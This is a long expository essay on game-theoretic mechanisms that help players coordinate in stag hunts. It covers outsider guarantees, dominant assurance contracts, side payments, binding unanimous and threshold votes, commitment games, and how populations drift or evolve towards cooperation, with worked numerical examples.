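The outsider has to make each player's part in z a dominant strategy. If the others do their part, the outsider must pay the player at least what she would gain by deviating. For cases where someone else deviates, the outsider can promise her as much as necessary, because it will never have to keep those promises.

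Mutual cooperation in the stag hunt is an equilibrium, so every term in the formula is 0. In the prisoner's dilemma where defecting against a cooperator pays 12, each player could gain 2 by leaving mutual cooperation, so the cost is 4. The outsider could promise 2 to each player who cooperates. Cooperating would then pay 12 against a cooperator, the same as defecting, and 1 against a defector, where defecting pays 0. The players would be much better off, but the outsider would have to pay 4 every time they played.

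In Monderer and Tennenholtz's congestion example, two users each choose between a fast service, worth 6 to someone who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. If they choose the same service, each gets half its value. An outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast service, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now better for the first user whatever the second does, and the slow service is better for the second user whatever the first does. The first user therefore gets 6, the second gets 4, and the outsider pays nothing. The game already had two equilibria in which the users chose different services, and the promises determine which user gets the fast one.

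Finding the cheapest promises is much harder when the outsider would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed to have proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that there is probably no efficient way to solve every case. Their proof turned a logical formula into a game in which suitable promises were supposed to exist only if some assignment of true and false made the formula true, but other researchers later found that such promises could exist for other formulas too. *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gave correct proofs for six players and, if mixtures of strategies can dominate, for two. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the problem is hard for two players even without such mixtures and with a budget of zero. This difficulty doesn't arise for a guarantee in a stag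 hunt, because the target is a single outcome and the formula for the cheapest promises gives the answer directly.

### Paying pledgers when the quorum fails

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a cheaper guarantee, the dominant assurance contract. In an ordinary assurance contract, people pledge money towards a project, and the pledges lapse if too few people sign up. In Tabarrok's version, everyone who pledged also receives a bonus if too few people sign up.

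Suppose a footbridge would cost 80 and be worth 10 to each of ten residents. An entrepreneur asks each of them to pledge 9 and will build it only if all ten do. If anyone refuses, she pays 1 to each person who pledged. A resident who pledges gains 1 whether or not the bridge is built, because she either pays 9 for a bridge worth 10 to her or receives the payment of 1. A resident who refuses gets 0 whatever the others do. Pledging is strictly dominant, so everyone pledges. The entrepreneur collects 90, spends 80 and keeps 10. She can lose at most 9, if nine people pledge and one refuses.

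This is much less than the 15 or 45 that an insurer might have to pay in the ten-player stag hunt, because the entrepreneur has no losses to reimburse. People who pledge spend nothing until they know that the project will go ahead. A sponsor could do the same in the stag hunt by asking each player to promise to cooperate if all ten promise, and paying 0.1 to each player who promised if anyone did not. Promising would be better than defecting in every case, and the sponsor would risk no more than 0.9.

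The weakness is that everybody must pledge. A resident who valued the bridge at only 5 would lose 4 if it went ahead, so she would refuse if she expected the others to pledge. The entrepreneur would then have to pay the other nine. Lowering the quorum to nine would fix this, and nine pledges would still cover the cost. But pledging would no longer be a dominant strategy, because a resident who expected the other nine to pledge could refuse and use the bridge for free.

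### Players who promise payments to one another

Players may not need an outsider to provide the guarantee. Suppose that in the two-player stag hunt Ann promises to pay Bob 2 if he cooperates and she does not. Bob now gets 10 from cooperating if Ann cooperates and 1 if she defects, so he will cooperate whatever she does. Ann knows this, so she expects 10 from cooperating and −2 from defecting. Both cooperate, and Ann pays nothing.

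Promises between players can also help in a prisoner's dilemma. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which each player gets 0 from mutual cooperation and −1 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −2. If each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, though only a weak one, because a player who defects alone still gets 0.

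However, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that the power to make such promises can backfire. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other:

| Ann's payoff, Bob's payoff | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ann goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best outcome for the pair is for Ann to swerve and Bob to go straight, which gives them 3 in total. But Ann can promise to pay Bob 20 if that happens. Swerving would then leave her with −19 if Bob went straight, so going straight is better for her whatever he does, and Bob has to swerve. Ann gets 2 instead of 1, and Bob gets 0 instead of 2. Like an insurer's promise, her promise works without ever being paid, but she has used it to commit herself to going straight at Bob's expense. Jackson and Wilkie proved that when players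 can make unlimited promises simultaneously, even a game with an efficient equilibrium can end up with only inefficient ones.

One cure would be to let any player cancel all the promises before play begins. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the promises are supposed to be binding. They propose that players make promises in small steps instead. In each round, every player can add promises up to a fixed cap, and another round follows only if everybody agrees. Their example is a game in which both players can stay where they are or move:

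| Ann's payoff, Bob's payoff | Bob stays | Bob moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Ann moves | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

If Ann and Bob both moved, their combined payoff would be 7, but Bob would lose, so they stay. With a single round of promises, Ann has to offer Bob only 1 for moving together. Moving together is then an equilibrium, because Bob gets −2 whether he moves or stays when Ann moves, but it leaves him worse off than if they had both stayed.

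With a cap of 1 per round, Ann can add 1 to her offer in each of six rounds, until moving together gives her 4 and Bob 3. If either departs from this plan, they stop making promises and both stay, which gives each 0. The threat is credible because anyone who moves alone loses 2, and a promise of 1 cannot make up for that. The cap therefore prevents either player from making a single promise large enough to eliminate the equilibrium they would fall back on.

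Geffner and colleagues proved that this works for any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, roughly one that small changes in payoffs cannot destroy. With a low enough cap, players can reach the highest total payoff and divide it in any way that makes everyone better off than in that equilibrium. The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks. Even if players can't pay one another and can only promise to destroy some of their own payoff, they can still reach any outcome that is better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium.

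These results show that a good equilibrium exists, but they don't show that players will reach it. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that bad equilibria created by the promises can't be much worse than the original ones, and that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned. In a stag hunt, however, it is uncertain whether players will avoid the inefficient outcome.

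The cap can even prevent cooperation. Ann's guarantee to Bob in the stag hunt worked because it was worth more than the 1 he would lose by cooperating alone. If the cap is below 1, she cannot offer enough in one round. If each expects the other to end the promises at once and defect, no single promise either can make will change the other's mind, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

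## Votes that become binding when everyone votes

Avramopoulos's second mechanism needs no insurer. Before deciding whether to cooperate, each player may vote for cooperation or abstain. If every player votes for it, any player who then defects must pay a penalty. If even one player abstains, everyone remains free to cooperate or defect.

Voting is an efficient way for a large group to communicate. The Internet's 50,000 or so networks cannot all talk to one another, because that would take about 1.25 billion separate conversations, but each could cast a vote.

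### The stag hunt with a vote

A player who doesn't vote knows that the result will be 0, so she only has to choose between cooperating (A) and defecting (D). A voter can make a separate plan for each result. X means voting and then cooperating only if the vote passes. Y means voting and then cooperating whatever the result. The two remaining plans involve defecting after a successful vote, and Avramopoulos ignores them on the assumption that the penalty is large enough to deter anyone from trying. The two-player game then looks like this:

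| A player's own payoff | Other chooses A | Other chooses D | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 10 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| Chooses D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses X | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chooses Y | 10 | −1 | 10 | 10 |

The four cells at the top left show the payoffs of the original stag hunt. The vote passes only in the four cells at the bottom right, where both players vote. X gets 0 against A because the vote fails and the X player defects, while the other player cooperates alone and loses 1. Y gets 10 against A because both players cooperate even though the vote fails.

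X weakly dominates D. Both give 0 against someone who does not vote, but X gives 10 against someone who does. Y weakly dominates A because they do equally well except against X, where Y gives 10 and A gives −1. Eliminating D and A leaves only X and Y, so both players vote, the vote passes and both cooperate.

The same comparisons hold for any number of players, because a player's vote matters only if everyone else votes. In that case, choosing X or Y makes the vote pass and brings about full cooperation, while choosing D or A makes it fail, and any other players who chose X then defect. Otherwise the vote fails anyway, so X does the same as D and Y does the same as A.

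The printed proofs contain two slips, neither of which affects the result. In 2016 Avramopoulos wrote that Y dominates X when he meant that Y dominates A. He corrected this in 2018, but then wrote that X could be eliminated when he meant A.

The 2016 statement is also true for two players. Once D has been eliminated, Y weakly dominates X, because Y gives 10 against A and X gives 0. Eliminating X at that point instead of A leaves A and Y, so both players would still cooperate, but perhaps without voting. Avramopoulos's prediction from weak dominance that everyone will vote therefore depends on the order of elimination in the two-player game.

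The prediction of cooperation does not depend on the order in which weakly dominated strategies are eliminated. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a class of games in which this order makes no real difference. According to *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, the order makes no real difference if, whenever a player is indifferent between two of her strategies given what the others are doing, the others are also indifferent between those two strategies.

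The voting game meets this condition with two players and with ten. For example, a player facing D gets 0 from either D or X, and the other player gets 0 in both cases. Different orders can then leave different strategies, but everyone's payoffs are the same.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that the vote in the two-player game has passed and that a voter who defects must pay P.

| A voter's payoff after the vote passes | Other cooperates | Other defects |
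|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 10 | −1 |
| Defects | −P | −P |

Once the vote has passed, a player whose counterpart cooperates does better by cooperating, even if the penalty P is zero. If the counterpart defects, cooperating is better only when P is greater than 1, the loss from cooperating alone. Any P above 1 therefore makes cooperating strictly dominant. Avramopoulos asks for a penalty at least as large as the investment. At exactly 1, a voter who expected the other to defect would be indifferent, so a slightly higher penalty is safer.

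In a stag hunt, nobody gains by breaking a promise to someone who keeps hers. A voter would break her promise only if she feared that the other voter would too, and the penalty removes that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting against a cooperator yields 12 instead of 10, the penalty would also have to outweigh the extra 2.

Without a penalty, the vote would be mere talk, and X would no longer dominate D.

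A smaller penalty still helps. With a penalty of 0.5, a voter in the two-player game should cooperate if she thinks the other is more than 1/22 likely to do so, compared with 1/11 without a penalty. In the ten-player game, where k cooperators each get 2k − 11, a lone cooperator loses 9, so full protection requires a penalty above 9. A penalty of 4 would be enough to make cooperating worthwhile for a voter who expected at least three others to cooperate, because four cooperators lose 3 each. Without a penalty, she would need to expect at least five others to cooperate.

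As with the insurer's payout, the size of the investment is a poor basis for setting the penalty when defecting brings a gain. If the hare were worth 3 and a lone deer hunter still ended up at −1, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

The organiser of a vote, unlike an insurer, risks no money, and each voter faces a penalty only for doing something she promised not to do.

### Why voting should be free

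The dominance argument fails if voting lowers a player's payoff at all. Suppose that voting in the two-player game reduces the voter's payoff by 0.1. Against a player who defects without voting, X then gives −0.1 and D gives 0. X no longer dominates D, and mutual defection is a strict equilibrium again.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models a similar arrangement for two players choosing technologies. A third party coordinates a commitment before play, players pay a fixed cost to join, and the commitment takes effect only if both accept. Otherwise each player makes the choice they would have made without it.

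A small fee does little harm when there are two players. Voting is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other is more than 1% likely to vote, whereas cooperating in the original game requires a probability of about 9%. In the ten-player game, however, a vote benefits the voter only if all nine other players vote. If each votes independently with the same probability, that probability has to exceed about 61% to justify a fee of 0.1, whereas cooperating without a vote is worthwhile above 50%. A voter therefore needs to be more optimistic than someone cooperating without a vote, even though she risks only 0.1 instead of 9.

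### What can still go wrong

Even when voting is free, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If one player chooses D, the other gets 0 from either D or X, and so has no reason to switch to X. This equilibrium was strict in the original game but is now weak. Avramopoulos considers this an important improvement, partly because players can now move from defection to cooperation without anyone losing at any step.

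With three or more players, there are further bad equilibria. Suppose eight of the ten players choose X and two choose D. The vote fails and everyone defects. If one of the two switched to X, the vote would still fail, so neither has a reason to change. If only one player chose D, she could gain 9 by switching to X, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium.

If the ten players choose only between D and X, there are 1,024 combinations of choices. In 1,013 of them at least two people do not vote, and each of these is an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates. These equilibria are all weak. A player who thinks there is any chance that the other nine will vote should vote too, but one who is sure that the vote will fail loses nothing by not voting.

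A single player can also block the vote, whether through hostility, carelessness or a failed Internet connection. Avramopoulos doubted that unanimity was realistic for thousands of players, because people and voting software make mistakes. If 50,000 voters each had a 99.99% chance of voting successfully, the vote would pass less than 1% of the time.

Insurance works much better than a unanimous vote when one player will never cooperate. In the ten-player game, the other nine could buy cover against losses, so defecting would still be a dominated strategy for them. All nine would cooperate and get 7 each. If the commitment required a unanimous vote, the one holdout would send them back to the original game. They would lose nothing by voting, but they would be no closer to cooperating.

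### Replacing unanimity with a threshold

The obvious fix is to make votes binding once enough people have voted. Avramopoulos suggests this for large groups and expects that once a large enough subset has adopted a technology, the rest will follow without any commitment. He does not calculate how large the subset must be, but the answer is simple in the ten-player game.

Suppose the votes bind only the voters, and only when at least six people vote. Six cooperators get 1 each, so a voter never loses by being bound. A seventh cooperator gets 3, so a seventh person would gain by joining, as would an eighth, ninth and tenth. X still weakly dominates D, because it gives the same payoff if the vote fails and a higher one if the vote passes.

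A threshold of five would be riskier. The five bound voters would lose 1 each unless somebody joined them. A non-voter would gain 1 by joining, so somebody probably would, but the voters would be relying on the others to notice this. A threshold of four could fail badly. A fifth cooperator would lose 1, so the other six might all stay out, and the four voters would then lose 3 each.

An organiser who is unsure of the break-even point should therefore set the threshold high. The voters would bear the loss if the organiser misjudged that point, whereas an insurer pays for its own mistakes.

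A threshold of six makes the vote much less likely to fail because of absentees. If each of the ten players had an independent 80% chance of voting, a vote requiring unanimity would pass 11% of the time, and one requiring six votes would pass 97% of the time. If four players always refused to cooperate, the other six would still gain. The threshold also reduces the number of equilibria without cooperation. Of the 1,024 combinations of D and X, only the 386 with four or fewer voters are now such equilibria. With five voters, anyone who has not voted can gain by becoming the sixth.

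Under a threshold, the organisers have to announce the result, because a non-voter needs to know that the vote has passed before she can safely join in. Under unanimity, she would already know that it had failed.

Counting votes is enough in the ten-player game, but in Avramopoulos's model of the Internet it also matters how the adopters are connected. Six networks scattered around the world might get no benefit from one another, and even a few thousand might get little. A threshold for secure routing would probably need to require votes from a connected group of networks.

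Lower thresholds work well here because a player who stays out of a successful stag hunt hurts only herself, unlike the resident who could use the footbridge without pledging towards it.

### Promising to match the other player

A player could also make her promise depend on what the others do instead of how they vote. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) analyses promises that players could make through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can change once they are running. Each player deposits money with a program and chooses a rule for how it responds to the other players' actions. The program then invests or returns the money. No court has to collect a penalty, because the player has already handed over the money.

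In their stag hunt, hunting stag together gives each player 3, hunting stag alone gives 0, and hunting hare gives 2. The rule they highlight is to match the other player's action. Apart from the perverse rule of always doing the opposite of the other player, there are three rules to choose from:

| A player's own payoff | Other always hunts stag | Other always hunts hare | Other matches |
|---|---|---|---|
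| Always hunts stag | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always hunts hare | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Matches | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Matching does at least as well as either alternative in every column. It avoids X's failure to cooperate with someone who cooperates without voting, and Y's loss of 1 against someone who defects. It's also simpler than the vote, because one rule replaces both X and Y.

If both players match, however, their rules are consistent with hunting stag together and with hunting hare together. The 3 in the bottom right corner depends on Gudmundsson and Hougaard's assumption that each player evaluates the rules by the consistent outcome she likes best, which assumes away part of the coordination problem. The vote avoids this ambiguity because two votes always lead to cooperation. A smart contract could do the same by first checking whether full cooperation is consistent with everyone's rules.

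As under the vote, it is still an equilibrium for both players to always hunt hare. The theory alone predicts very little in larger groups. Gudmundsson and Hougaard proved that with four or more players, any outcome can be an equilibrium if the players can choose any rules they like.

They therefore concentrate on safe rules, which never leave a player with less than she could guarantee herself, and on rules under which a player never invests less because others invest more. In games where everyone's payoff depends on the smallest investment, they recommend promising to match the lowest investment among the others. When investing is risky enough, this promise is weakly dominant as long as the others also use rules of the second kind.

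### Players who could commit but don't

Two players may not need a vote if each can give up some of her own options in advance, as an army does when it burns its bridges. In *Coordinating by Not Committing* (2013), Dutta and Ishii proved that this ability leads to a single outcome, in which both cooperate, in a broad class of two-player stag hunts. The published version, *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* (2016), contains the same result.

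In their model, one or more rounds of commitment come before the game. In each round, both players choose at the same time between three moves:

- They can permanently give up one or more of their actions, at a small cost.
- They can declare, free of charge, that they will make no commitments from then on.
- They can pass, which lets them commit later if the other player does something other than pass.

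The commitment rounds end when nobody who can still commit does so, and the players then choose from their remaining actions. Dutta and Ishii look for equilibria in which each player's plan is best at every stage and nobody chooses at random during the commitment rounds. Their theorems require that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The game with payoffs of 10, −1 and 0 fails this condition because a defector always gets 0, but a slight change to the payoffs would fix it.

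One of their examples is a much harder stag hunt. Two cooperators get 100 each, a lone cooperator gets 20, and a defector gets 90 against a cooperator and 80 against another defector. A player should cooperate only if she is at least 6/7 sure that the other will. Defection is strongly risk-dominant, so many theorists would expect both players to defect.

Suppose that giving up an action costs 1. There are three main ways in which Ann and Bob might end up defecting, and each gives somebody a reason to do something else:

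- If neither commits and both defect, each gets 80. Ann could give up defecting instead. Bob would see this and cooperate, because 100 is better than 90, and Ann would get 99.
- If both give up cooperating at the same time, each gets 79. Ann would do better to declare that she will make no commitments. Bob could still only defect, so she would defect too, but she would keep the full 80.
- If only Ann gives up cooperating, she gets 79. She could have given up defecting and got 99.

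In the outcome that survives, neither commits and both cooperate, which gives them 100 each. When Ann doesn't commit, Bob can infer that she expects him to cooperate, because otherwise she would have paid 1 to make him do so. Having the option to commit is enough to bring about cooperation, just as the availability of insurance was in the previous section.

Committing must have a cost. If it were free, both players giving up cooperation at the same time would be an equilibrium, since neither would gain by holding back. Dutta and Ishii note that earlier models with free commitments, including one by Nava in which commitments required unanimous agreement, preserved the equilibria of the original game. The cost must also be small compared with the differences between payoffs, which in this example means below 5.

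This is the reverse of the voting mechanism, where a small fee brings back the strict bad equilibrium. Ann can pay 1 and be confident of gaining 19 because Bob can see her commitment and respond to it, whereas a lone voter who pays a fee gets nothing for it.

The free declaration matters in games with more than two actions. In one of Dutta and Ishii's examples, the players have four ways to coordinate, which pay the first player 10, 5, 4 and 2. Without the declaration, both might give up the two best options and settle for 4. Each would go along because the other would expect her to give up the same options a round later, and if she still refused, they would end up with 2. A player can escape this pressure by declaring that she will never commit.

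If players can choose at random during the commitment rounds, cooperation is no longer the only outcome. Dutta and Ishii describe an equilibrium of a game in which the better outcome pays 2 each and the worse one pays 1 each. When committing costs 0.01, each player commits to the worse action about 98% of the time. They defend ruling out randomising by arguing that an equilibrium without it always exists in the commitment rounds, and that the outcomes of randomising depend on the exact costs. That is a reasonable way to choose between predictions, but it does not show that real players would avoid the worse outcome.

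In other games, the ability to commit can lead to worse outcomes. In another of their examples, the original game has a single equilibrium, in which each player gets 8, but once players can commit, an outcome in which each gets 6 also becomes possible.

Their theorems also cover only two players. Ann can change Bob's best choice by herself, because he needs only one partner. In the ten-player game, a player who gave up defecting would barely change the position of the other nine, since each would still need four more cooperators besides her before joining was worthwhile. Unlike separate, unconditional commitments, a conditional vote with a threshold protects early movers.

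## Whether a population gets there step by step

Dominance arguments predict what players will choose after thinking a game through, but a population such as the Internet's networks changes as its members switch one by one. Avramopoulos therefore judges a mechanism mainly by whether a group can get from any starting point to full cooperation through moves by one player at a time, none of which hurts the player who makes it.

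### The deployment graph

To check this, he draws a game as a deployment graph. Each point is a state, meaning one combination of all the players' strategies. Each arrow is a change of strategy by one player, which leads to another state. The strict graph contains only changes that raise that player's payoff. The ordinal graph also contains changes that leave the payoff the same, which he calls drift.

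The two-player stag hunt has four states: both players cooperate, both defect, only Ann cooperates, or only Bob cooperates. If only Ann cooperates, one arrow leads to mutual cooperation, because Bob gains 10 by joining her, and another leads to mutual defection, because Ann gains 1 by defecting. The state where only Bob cooperates has the same two arrows with the roles reversed. No arrow leaves mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The strict and ordinal graphs are identical here because every switch changes the payoff of the player who makes it.

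One state is incrementally deployable against another if a path of any number of arrows leads to it from the other. Mutual cooperation is incrementally deployable against the two mixed states but not against mutual defection. This ordinal definition is more lenient than engineers' usual sense of the term, because a path counts even if the early adopters gain nothing.

A sink equilibrium is a set of states in which following the arrows can take players from any state to any other, and no arrow leads out. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005. The set can be a single state, such as mutual cooperation, or a loop that players go round forever. Every finite game has at least one. If players take turns at random and might follow any arrow from their current state, they will eventually reach a sink, though which one may depend on chance.

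A strongly maximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that lies in a sink of the ordinal graph, and every outcome in that sink must also be a Nash equilibrium. The weak equilibrium that arises when cooperating alone gives 0 does not qualify, because Ann could drift from defecting to cooperating, Bob would then gain 10 by joining her, and neither would go back.

Drift can also lead players away from an equilibrium without taking them anywhere better. Avramopoulos gives a two-player example, due to Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, with only one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. One player can leave it without lowering their own payoff, and profitable moves then lead through the other states and back to the start. This game has no strongly maximal equilibrium.

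### The stag hunt without a mechanism

Avramopoulos's Theorem 4 states that stag hunts are weakly acyclic, which means that profitable moves lead from any state to an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. In his proof, cooperators who would rather defect do so first, one at a time. Any cooperators who remain are content. If some players are still cooperating but others are not, some defector must want to join, because otherwise the state would be a third equilibrium, besides universal cooperation and universal defection. When she joins, the other cooperators do better, so none of them wants to leave. More defectors join in the same way until everyone cooperates.

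In the ten-player game, the outcome depends on how many players cooperate at the start. With four or fewer cooperators, profitable moves lead only to universal defection, and with six or more they lead only to universal cooperation. With five, each of the ten players would gain 1 by switching, so the two outcomes are equally likely if a random player moves first.

Groups whose members differ may take a roundabout route to cooperation. Suppose Ann wants to cooperate only if Bob does, Bob only if Carla does, and Carla only if Ann does. If only Ann cooperates at first, Carla joins her, and Ann then leaves because Bob is not cooperating. Bob joins Carla, who leaves because Ann has gone. Ann joins Bob, who leaves because Carla has gone, and Ann is alone again. They cannot stay in this loop forever, because whenever two of them are cooperating, the third would also gain by joining, and once all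 three cooperate, nobody wants to leave.

Such loops weaken one of Avramopoulos's arguments for his new kind of equilibrium. He proves that strongly maximal equilibria always exist, and have other attractive properties, in ordinal potential games. In these games, we can assign each state a number that rises exactly when the player who moves gains. A loop of profitable moves makes this impossible, because the number would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value. His argument therefore does not cover some stag hunts.

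### A third equilibrium

There is also a gap in the proof of Theorem 4. It assumes that universal cooperation and universal defection are the only equilibria in definite choices, but Avramopoulos's definition of a stag hunt does not guarantee this when the players differ. In the following four-player game, defecting always gives 0:

| Number of cooperators, including the player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
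| Payoff to Ann or Bob for cooperating | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Payoff to Carla or Dan for cooperating | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

This game meets all the conditions in the definition. Suppose Ann and Bob cooperate while Carla and Dan defect. Ann's or Bob's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 by defecting, and Carla's or Dan's would drop from 0 to −1 by cooperating. Each player would lose by switching alone, so this is a third strict equilibrium.

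Theorem 4 still holds, because the path in the proof ends at an equilibrium even in this game. The proof also claims that the path must end in universal cooperation or universal defection, but this requires a further condition, such as van Damme and Carlsson's assumption that the players are identical. Without such a condition, the path may end with only some players cooperating. Something similar could happen on the Internet if the operators of a few well-connected networks secured the routes among themselves and other operators saw no reason to follow.

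### The path with insurance

By Theorem 6, when insurance is available, universal cooperation without cover is the only sink in both the strict and the ordinal graph. With a premium of 0.1 and a payout of 1.2, two players can reach it from mutual defection in three moves. Ann first buys cover and cooperates, which raises her payoff from 0 to 0.1. Bob then cooperates uninsured and gains 10. Finally, Ann drops her cover and saves the premium. Each move strictly benefits the player who makes it, so the path does not depend on drift.

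The graph leaves out how a move affects the other players, so it does not show the moral hazard of a flat payout, which gives five insured players in the ten-player game a reason to keep a sixth out.

Insurance also works in the four-player game if the insurer offers the players different policies. Starting from the third equilibrium, Carla would lose 1 if only three people cooperated, so she buys a policy that would then pay her more than that loss plus the premium. Dan then gains 1 by joining, and Carla drops her policy. Her policy has to pay whenever fewer than four people cooperate, whereas Ann needs cover only against cooperating alone. If the insurer offered everyone Ann's policy, Carla would turn it down and the group would stay at two cooperators.

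### The path with a vote

With the unanimous vote, every strongly maximal equilibrium involves full cooperation (Theorem 8). In the two-player game, Ann can switch from defecting to X (voting, then cooperating only if the vote passes) without lowering her payoff. Bob then gains 10 by making the same switch.

Avramopoulos's proof for larger groups first moves every defector to X, which never hurts the player who switches. It then moves everyone who cooperates without voting to X, and this step can fail. Suppose eight of the ten players cooperate without voting and the other two have chosen X. The vote fails, so each of the eight gets 5. If one of them switched to X, the vote would still fail, and that player would defect and get 0.

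The fix is to move these players to Y instead, so that they vote and cooperate whatever the result. A player who was going to cooperate anyway loses nothing by voting. After at most ten moves, everyone has voted and cooperates. No permitted move leads away from full cooperation, because a player who stopped cooperating, or caused anyone else to stop, would lower her own payoff.

The repaired path also works in the four-player game. From the third equilibrium, Carla and Dan switch to X and then Ann switches to Y, without changing anything. When Bob also switches to Y, the vote passes and his payoff rises from 1 to 3.

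In the two-player game, both players cooperate in 7 of the 16 states, and these seven form a single sink of the ordinal graph. In some of them nobody votes, because once both players cooperate, they can stop voting without lowering their payoffs. Avramopoulos therefore predicts that everyone will cooperate but not that everyone will vote.

The vote meets a weaker test than the insurance does. With three or more players, the first voters gain nothing by voting, so universal defection is still a sink in the strict graph and a population can leave it only by drift.

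### How long drift takes

We can know that a population will eventually reach full cooperation without knowing when. Suppose that all ten players start by defecting and that at each turn one player, picked at random, reconsiders her choice between D and X. She chooses X if it gives her a higher payoff and tosses a coin if the payoffs are equal.

Voters then drift back to defecting as easily as defectors drift towards voting, so the number of voters hovers around five. The ten players need about 1,350 turns on average to reach a unanimous vote. The wait roughly doubles with each added player, and twenty players need about 1.2 million turns. If each player reconsiders once a day, ten players will take about four and a half months and twenty about 160 years.

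Other arrangements are much faster:

| Arrangement for ten players who all start by defecting | Average number of turns until all cooperate |
|---|---|
| Unanimous vote, with indifferent players tossing a coin | 1,350 |
| Unanimous vote, with indifferent players voting nine times in ten | 42 |
| Vote that binds once six people vote, with indifferent players tossing a coin | 44 |
| Insurance | 29 |

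Insurance is fastest because each player gains by cooperating on her first turn and never switches back. A vote that needs only six voters succeeds quickly because chance alone tends to produce five.

This advantage disappears in large groups if the threshold is above half. Ten coin tosses often give at least 60% heads, but 1,000 tosses almost never do. If 1,000 players each reconsidered once a day and the vote needed 600 of them, the average wait would be about half a million years.

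The coin toss is a pessimistic assumption. A player who sees any chance that her vote will be decisive has a reason to vote and no reason to withdraw, and the table shows how much even a moderate leaning towards voting helps. Still, a mechanism that relies on drift needs something that makes players lean towards voting, such as a deadline or a recommendation.

### Populations that imitate and experiment

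In the deployment graph, players never make moves that hurt themselves. Real populations sometimes make transitions that seem to require such moves. Avramopoulos mentions Facebook, which attracted users from MySpace even though its first users gained little from joining a network with few members. Evolutionary models allow for such transitions by letting players experiment.

In a typical model, 100 players meet one another in pairs. From time to time, one player compares her average payoff with that of another player picked at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Here Δ is how much more the other player earns, and β measures how strongly players respond to this difference. If β is 0.1, a player has about a 60% chance of copying someone who earns 4 more. Very rarely, a player tries a new strategy at random, and it either dies out or spreads to everyone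 before anyone tries another. The model gives the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

Applied to the two-player stag hunt with β at 0.1, this method gives a single cooperator among 99 defectors about a 3% chance of converting the whole population, compared with 1% for a strategy no better or worse than defecting. If a vote is available, one player who adopts X has about a 7% chance.

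The vote matters far more when a lone cooperator loses a lot. If the loss were 15 instead of 1, cooperation would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of spreading without a vote. X would still have a 7% chance of spreading, because a player who uses X never cooperates alone with a defector.

### Firms that agree in advance

The published models of prior commitment study harder problems than the stag hunt. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, consider two firms that would do best as a pair by investing in different technologies. One of their examples has these payoffs:

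| A firm's own payoff | Other firm chooses high-benefit | Other firm chooses low-benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses high-benefit | 2 | 5 |
| Chooses low-benefit | 1 | 0 |

The high-benefit technology is better for each firm whatever the other does, so without an agreement both choose it and get 2 each. If they chose different technologies, they would earn 6 in total, but one firm would get only 1 unless the other compensated it.

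In the model, a firm can propose to its partner that they choose different technologies and share the proceeds equally. The proposer pays a cost ε to arrange the deal, and each firm gets (6 − ε)/2 after sharing. A firm that accepts and then breaks the agreement pays its partner compensation δ. Some firms propose, some accept without proposing, some refuse, and some accept and then break the agreement.

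Ogbo and colleagues worked out when proposing is more likely to displace each non-proposing strategy than the reverse. For these equal-sharing deals, the conditions are

ε < b + c − 2 max(a, d)  and  δ > (3ε − b − c + 2 max(a, d))/4

Here b and c are the payoffs to the high-benefit firm and the low-benefit firm when they choose differently, a is the payoff when both choose high, and d is the payoff when both choose low. In the example, ε must be less than 2, the amount the pair gains by coordinating. If ε is 1, δ only has to be more than 0.25.

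Commitment spreads more easily when competition is fierce. The payoffs above assume that two firms with the same technology each keep half of its benefit. If ε is 0.1, commitment spreads as long as this share is below about 0.66. The cut-off falls to 0.58 when ε is 1 and to 0.5 when ε is 2. Below the cut-off, agreements raise the average payoff, and the gain grows as competition gets fiercer. Above it, they bring little benefit and can reduce the average payoff, presumably because firms pay to arrange deals they hardly need.

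Simulations with groups of five firms gave a similar result. Commitment did well when the market had room for two firms with the high-benefit technology, but not when it had room for all five.

### Paying people to join or to comply

In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, a third party arranges the agreement and has a limited budget to support it. Firms can gain by breaking the agreement. If the arrangement costs 1, two firms that keep to it get 2.5 each, but a firm that joins, adopts the high-benefit technology and refuses to pay compensation gets 4.5 and leaves its partner with 0.5.

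The institution can split its budget between rewarding firms for joining and either rewarding those that comply or punishing those that do not. In simulations with 100 players and β at 0.1, larger budgets led to more coordination. When the whole budget went to compliance, rewards worked better than punishments, mostly by getting firms that would have joined and cheated to comply instead.

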